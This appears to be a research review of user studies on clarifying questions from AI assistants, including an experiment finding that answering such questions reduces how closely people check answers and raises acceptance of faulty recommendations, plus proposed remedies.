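An assistant can also state its assumption and start work, for example by saying that it will cover Germany and Japan. The user needs to step in only if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the user takes half a minute to read the assumption and notices a wrong one three-quarters of the time, early enough to avoid any waste. With the other figures from the first example, the average loss in minutes would be as follows.

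| | 40% chance of misreading | 5% chance of misreading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start without asking | 12 | 1.5 |
| Ask a question that settles it | 2 | 2 |
| State the assumption and start | 3.5 | 0.9 |

With these numbers, asking is better than stating the assumption when the chance of a misreading is above 20%, and worse below that. Stating the assumption only in the finished report would be much less useful, because the time would already have been spent, but it could still stop the user from acting on a report about the wrong countries.

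The closest evidence comes from agents that Pu and colleagues told not to disturb a busy user and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. These agents asked a third fewer questions than agents given no instructions about the user, and kept about 70% of the gain. They did not have to state their assumptions, so the result is better evidence about silent guessing than about assumptions that a user can correct.

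Covering several readings of a request works well in short answers. An assistant could name both Munich and Harbin in one sentence and explain which ranking leads to each. This approach also suits users who don't yet know which reading they want. But a request with three ambiguous points, each with two readings, has eight possible meanings, so OpenAI's advice to cover every plausible reading is harder to follow in a long report.

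An editable plan shows many assumptions at once, including ones the assistant would not have thought to ask about. This could be an advantage, since even IntentRL's questions uncovered at most about a third of the simulated users' hidden preferences. But users can correct only what the plan spells out. They can't tell from a heading such as "Job creation" whether the report will count temporary construction jobs. A plan can also cause the same delay as a question if the assistant waits for approval.

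None of these benchmarks compares asking clarifying questions with stating assumptions, addressing multiple readings of the request, or offering an editable plan. These comparisons would be fairly easy to add, because a simulated user that can answer a question can also correct an assumption or edit a plan.

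## Experiments on how answering clarifying questions changes scrutiny

In an experiment with 180 people, Zheng and colleagues tested whether replying to clarifying questions changes how carefully people read the answer that follows. People who answered two questions spent less time on the assistant's answer and accepted more answers, both right and wrong, without changing them. They were most likely to accept a mistake when it was in a part of the decision that one of the questions had covered.

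### A lock that arrives too late

Each participant worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment in Chicago. A brief listing three requirements stayed on screen beside the chat. The assistant answered half the participants at once, and first asked the other half two questions about their preferences, each with two options. Every answer was about 200 words, with one paragraph for each of the three parts of the decision. One of each person's three answers met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

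In one decision, the user needs a smart lock with a keypad, installed within a week, so that a neighbour can get in to feed the cat for eleven days. The assistant might ask whether the user would rather fit the lock themselves or have someone do it. If the user prefers to fit it, the assistant recommends doing so, which is free. In the correct version of the answer, the installation can be finished within five days. In the faulty version, the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive, so the recommendation follows the preference the user gave in the conversation but misses the deadline in the brief.

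Some of the other mistakes took a little arithmetic to spot. For example, one apartment cost $1,490 a month plus $105 for heat and hot water, which put it over the $1,550 limit. Every paragraph reported its sources accurately, so participants could find all the mistakes by comparing the answer with the brief. They then either accepted the answer as it was or selected paragraphs to change and wrote a request to the assistant.

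### Less time and more acceptance

| | No questions | Two questions first | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Answers for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty answers whose mistake people named | 38% | 30% | No |
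| Confidence in using the answer (out of 100) | 61 | 68 | Yes |

The difference in review time is about half a standard deviation. Reading 200 words takes about 50 seconds at an ordinary speed, so 55 seconds is enough to read the answer once but leaves little time to compare it with the brief. People also reviewed correct answers faster after answering clarifying questions, so the difference doesn't come only from people who found a mistake and stopped to think about it. They may have needed less time partly because the questions had already introduced some of the options.

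People who answered clarifying questions felt that the assistant understood their needs better (5.4 compared with 4.9 out of 7) and were more satisfied with it (5.3 compared with 4.9). They also felt less need to double-check its answers, though they still rated that need 5.1 on average, compared with 5.7 for the other group.

Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for faulty ones, so the gap between them hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them). We would expect this if the questions reassured people without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

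At the rates in the table, people would still make more good decisions after answering clarifying questions than without them, as long as the assistant was right more than about 46% of the time. This calculation counts every rejection of a correct answer as a bad decision, although some people had good reason to want a different option.

The experiment also fixed the number of mistakes, whereas in practice clarifying questions should prevent some by reducing misreadings. If people accept 52% of wrong answers after questions and 39% without them, the questions have to prevent more than a quarter of the errors for people to accept fewer wrong answers overall. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are wrong without questions. If questions cut this to 6%, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted falls from 3.9% to 3.1%. If they cut it only to 9%, that share rises to 4.7%.

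### Mistakes in the parts the questions touched

The assistant asked about two of the three parts of each decision. For people who answered questions, one of the two mistakes was in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other was in the part it hadn't.

| | No questions | Questions about the other parts | Question about the faulty part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the whole answer | 39% | 43% | 60% |
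| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the mistake | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Said later that they had noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% |
| How the assistant chose between the two options in the faulty paragraph | At random | At random | From the user's reply |

People named the mistake much less often when a question had covered the faulty part of the decision, but about as often as people who had answered no questions when the questions were about other parts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question and then seeing the reply reflected in the answer makes that part of the task feel settled. Someone who sees that the answer takes into account their wish to fit the lock themselves may not go back to check the deadline.

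This also counts against the more hopeful idea that questions help people catch mistakes on a topic by drawing attention to it. The first two columns are less conclusive. The difference between 57% and 59% has a margin of error of at least 12 points, by a rough calculation, so questions could still have moderately affected scrutiny of the parts they didn't cover.

After the last decision, the researchers explained each mistake and asked whether the participant had noticed it. Participants had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the mistake, and in 90% of the cases where they said they had only suspected a problem. Hindsight may have led some of them to overstate what they had noticed or suspected. If their memories are roughly accurate, suspicion alone rarely led them to ask for a change.

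### Being asked or getting what they wanted

The answers after questions also suited people better, so it is hard to tell why people accepted more of them. When no question covered a part of the decision, the system picked one of the two options at random. If people had a preference in all three parts, an answer without questions would match every preference one time in eight, compared with half the time for an answer after two questions. People did ask for preference-based changes less often after questions (11% of answers, compared with 19% without questions).

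This makes the result for faulty answers harder to interpret. Someone who rejects a faulty answer only because they want a different hotel has missed the mistake, but still counts as having rejected the answer. Fewer people have such a reason after answering questions, so acceptance of faulty answers would rise even if people found just as many mistakes. Whether people named the mistake is a more direct measure, and the difference between the groups (38% and 30%) was not significant. The evidence that questions made people miss more mistakes overall is therefore weaker than the evidence that they made people accept more answers.

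People who had answered questions named the mistake less often in the asked parts than in the unasked parts (23% compared with 37%), a significant difference that is harder to explain by preference alone. Fit could still contribute indirectly, because a person who dislikes the recommended option may read that paragraph more closely and find the mistake. Zheng and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations, and they think both played a part.

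Comparing people who answered no questions with people whose questions concerned other parts of the answer comes closest to isolating the effect of being asked. Both groups saw a randomly chosen option in the faulty paragraph, and they caught the mistake about equally often. So there is no sign here that being asked makes people careless about everything in an answer. A cleaner experiment would collect preferences in a survey a week earlier, so that the assistant could personalise some people's answers without asking them anything.

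*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested personalisation without clarifying questions. In the experiment, 407 people in the UK decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for a fictional flood barrier. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some people, it explained its arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds, and the personal analogies made no detectable difference to their decisions or their trust. When the assistant had a neutral tone, the analogies made its arguments about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale.

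This makes it less likely that people accept an answer merely because it mentions them. But Yazan and colleagues personalised only the framing, whereas the answers in the smart-lock experiment recommended what the user had chosen. Yazan and colleagues also cite a study in which matching explanations to people's criteria raised agreement with an AI's advice in two of three tasks. The better fit of the recommendations may therefore still explain much of the extra acceptance.

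Older research suggests that being asked questions can also have its own effect. In *Consumer Responses to Preference Elicitation Processes in Destination Recommendation Systems*, Gretzel (2004) had 401 people use a website that recommended places for a spring-break holiday. The topic of the questions made little difference to how people rated the recommendation. The form of the questions and, to some extent, their number had small effects. Asking people directly about their preferences seemed to persuade them more than inferring those preferences.

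In a later study, *Persuasion in Recommender Systems*, Gretzel and Fesenmaier (2006) found that people judged the value of the questioning partly by its relevance, transparency and length, and by the effort it required. That judgment influenced how well they thought the recommendation suited them. Both studies measured opinions of a recommendation, so they can't show whether people became worse at finding its faults.

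### Less scrutiny without a clear rise in trust

General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between people who answered questions and people who didn't. But 81% of those who answered questions agreed that being asked had made them trust the final answer more. These results are compatible, since a person can trust one answer more without trusting the assistant more in general. General trust may also have risen by too little for the experiment to detect, since even the 0.4-point difference in satisfaction was only just significant.

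Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and others that found clarifying questions can raise trust and confidence but also demand more mental effort. But only 17% of Zheng's participants who were asked two questions agreed that answering them took extra effort, and they found the assistant's answers about as demanding to evaluate as the other group did.

Google researchers found similar benefits for people with real health questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people try two chatbots, one of which Google had trained to ask about their situation. Participants found that chatbot more helpful, relevant and tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. In an earlier round of interviews, 8 of 10 people preferred a version that asked questions for four turns before giving any answer. One said they felt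 "a little more confident" because it asked for more information.

That confidence may have been justified, because a chatbot that knows more about someone's symptoms can give better information. Sayres and colleagues didn't plant any errors or measure accuracy, so they can't tell whether it was. The question-asking chatbot also showed its current answer in a separate column, which could explain some of the difference in ratings. People had longer conversations with it, but mainly because they were replying to its questions, so the extra length isn't evidence that they examined its answers more closely.

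The smart-lock experiment partly supports Pyae's view that checking is a routine separate from trust, because scrutiny fell without a significant rise in general trust. But if checking were a fixed routine, two questions from the assistant shouldn't have weakened it. Participants' reported habits also did little to prevent mistakes. Of the 180 people, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI, yet the full group accepted nearly half of the faulty answers.

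### Good and poor questions in web search

Zheng and colleagues screened their clarifying questions for quality, and participants rated them about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Real assistants also ask poor questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues studied both good and poor questions with 89 people who searched the web for useful pages on assigned topics. For someone planning a trip to Bellevue, Washington, a good question was which Bellevue they meant, while a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

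Participants saved the pages they thought were relevant, and the researchers counted how many of these were. The percentages in the table are the average number of relevant pages saved divided by the average number of pages saved.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Pages saved | Relevant pages saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.33 | 3.6 | 1.9 (51%) |
| Poor only | 3.00 | 3.8 | 2.2 (57%) |
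| Middling only | 3.63 | 3.2 | 1.6 (50%) |
| Good only | 3.65 | 5.8 | 3.0 (51%) |

People who saw only good questions saved more relevant pages than people who saw none, but also more irrelevant ones. In both groups, about half of the saved pages were relevant, so there is no sign that good questions made people better at judging relevance. The paper doesn't mark any of these differences as significant, and an irrelevant page is a less serious problem than a false claim.

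The results for time are harder to interpret. People who saw no clarifying questions spent an average of 47 seconds on each page of search results, while those who saw them spent 18 to 37 seconds, depending on the quality of the current question and the one before it. Less time per page may mean less scrutiny, but people who saw a question with every search also viewed more than twice as many pages, because each reply started a new search. Their sessions were longer overall, though not significantly.

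A good question also seemed to make people examine what came next more closely. When the current question was good, they spent 31 seconds on the page if the previous question had also been good, and 18 seconds if it had been poor. Zou and colleagues think this is because good questions lead to better search results, which are worth more attention. The smart-lock experiment found a different effect, perhaps because a searcher still has to choose from a list of pages, whereas an assistant gives a finished recommendation.

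*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), an earlier and larger experiment, also found that good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction. Poor and even middling questions did harm, and the paper concluded that people may do better with no questions than with these. In the later experiment, however, middling questions scored well for satisfaction. Neither experiment tested whether people miss more errors after a good question than after a poor one. If feeling understood lowers scrutiny, the best questions could lower it most.

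### From short decisions to research reports

Mistakes in research reports are often false or unsupported claims. In a pilot study with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues tested both a broken requirement and a factual error that contradicted a source. Six people found the broken requirement, but only one found the factual error. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main experiment because so few people found them that any effect of the questions would have been hard to see. The effect would also be hard to see in research reports if readers rarely notice their factual errors.

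Clarifying questions could still matter if they make people less likely to open sources, since readers often need a source to find a factual error. In the main experiment, people opened sources for 37% of answers that followed clarifying questions and 46% of answers that didn't. The difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable drop. Participants also had little reason to open a source, because they could find every mistake using the brief alone.

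The requirements weren't the participants' own either. Someone who needed a lock within a week would probably notice a two-week delivery more readily than someone who had read about the deadline a minute earlier. But the researchers had told participants to compare each answer with the requirements, and people at home don't get that reminder. The first difference probably raised acceptance of unsuitable answers in the experiment and the second probably lowered it, so the acceptance rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for everyday use.

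### Possible remedies

Zheng and colleagues proposed three remedies but did not test them. An assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its answer rest on assumptions. It could run extra checks on the parts its questions asked about, since users are most likely to miss mistakes there. Or, after answering, it could ask the user to compare a proposed schedule with their deadline. The researchers warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make the problem worse.

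Earlier experiments give the third idea some indirect support. Making people stop and think reduced overreliance in some of them, although people liked these interventions less. In another, questions that prompted reasoning helped people recognise flawed claims.

An assistant could also restate the user's requirements and ask for confirmation. Researchers don't seem to have tested this directly, and the smart-lock experiment gives some reason to doubt it would be enough, because people missed the mistakes even with the requirements on screen beside the answer. It might help more to put each requirement next to the detail meant to meet it, such as "installed within one week" beside "bracket arrives in two weeks".

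The closest remedy that has been tested is letting users edit an AI agent's plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent that planned and then carried out six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Half could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. For the three tasks whose original plans had faults, people judged correctly whether to trust the plan only 3% to 27% of the time, and being able to edit it did not significantly help.

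Editing did improve one faulty plan, which had combined two actions in a single step and so caused the agent to miss a payment. The agent never completed this task correctly with the original plan, but did so in 10% to 13% of cases when people could edit it. But people also made good plans worse. The three that started with a perfect score of 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty plans because they looked plausible. People could trust a restated list of requirements for the same reason.

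Restating users' replies could at least expose their mistakes. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), 12% to 17% of people's replies contradicted the description of the product they were supposed to find. At that rate, a person who answers two questions has roughly a 23% to 31% chance of getting at least one wrong. People probably make fewer mistakes about their own preferences than about a product's features, but an assistant that acts on a mistaken reply will produce the wrong report however well it follows instructions.

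The position of a reminder matters too. In one round of interviews by Sayres and colleagues, only one person in ten directly answered the questions the chatbot placed within or after its long answers. Others hadn't noticed the questions or thought they were rhetorical. If a long report ends with a prompt to check the deadline, a reader could just as easily skip it.

Extra checks by the assistant wouldn't depend on the user's attention. The one-week deadline and the two-week delivery were both in the text, so software could have compared them before the user saw the answer. Such checks would work best for requirements the user has stated clearly. They would help much less with a wrong figure in a research report, because the assistant would need reliable outside evidence to recognise the error.
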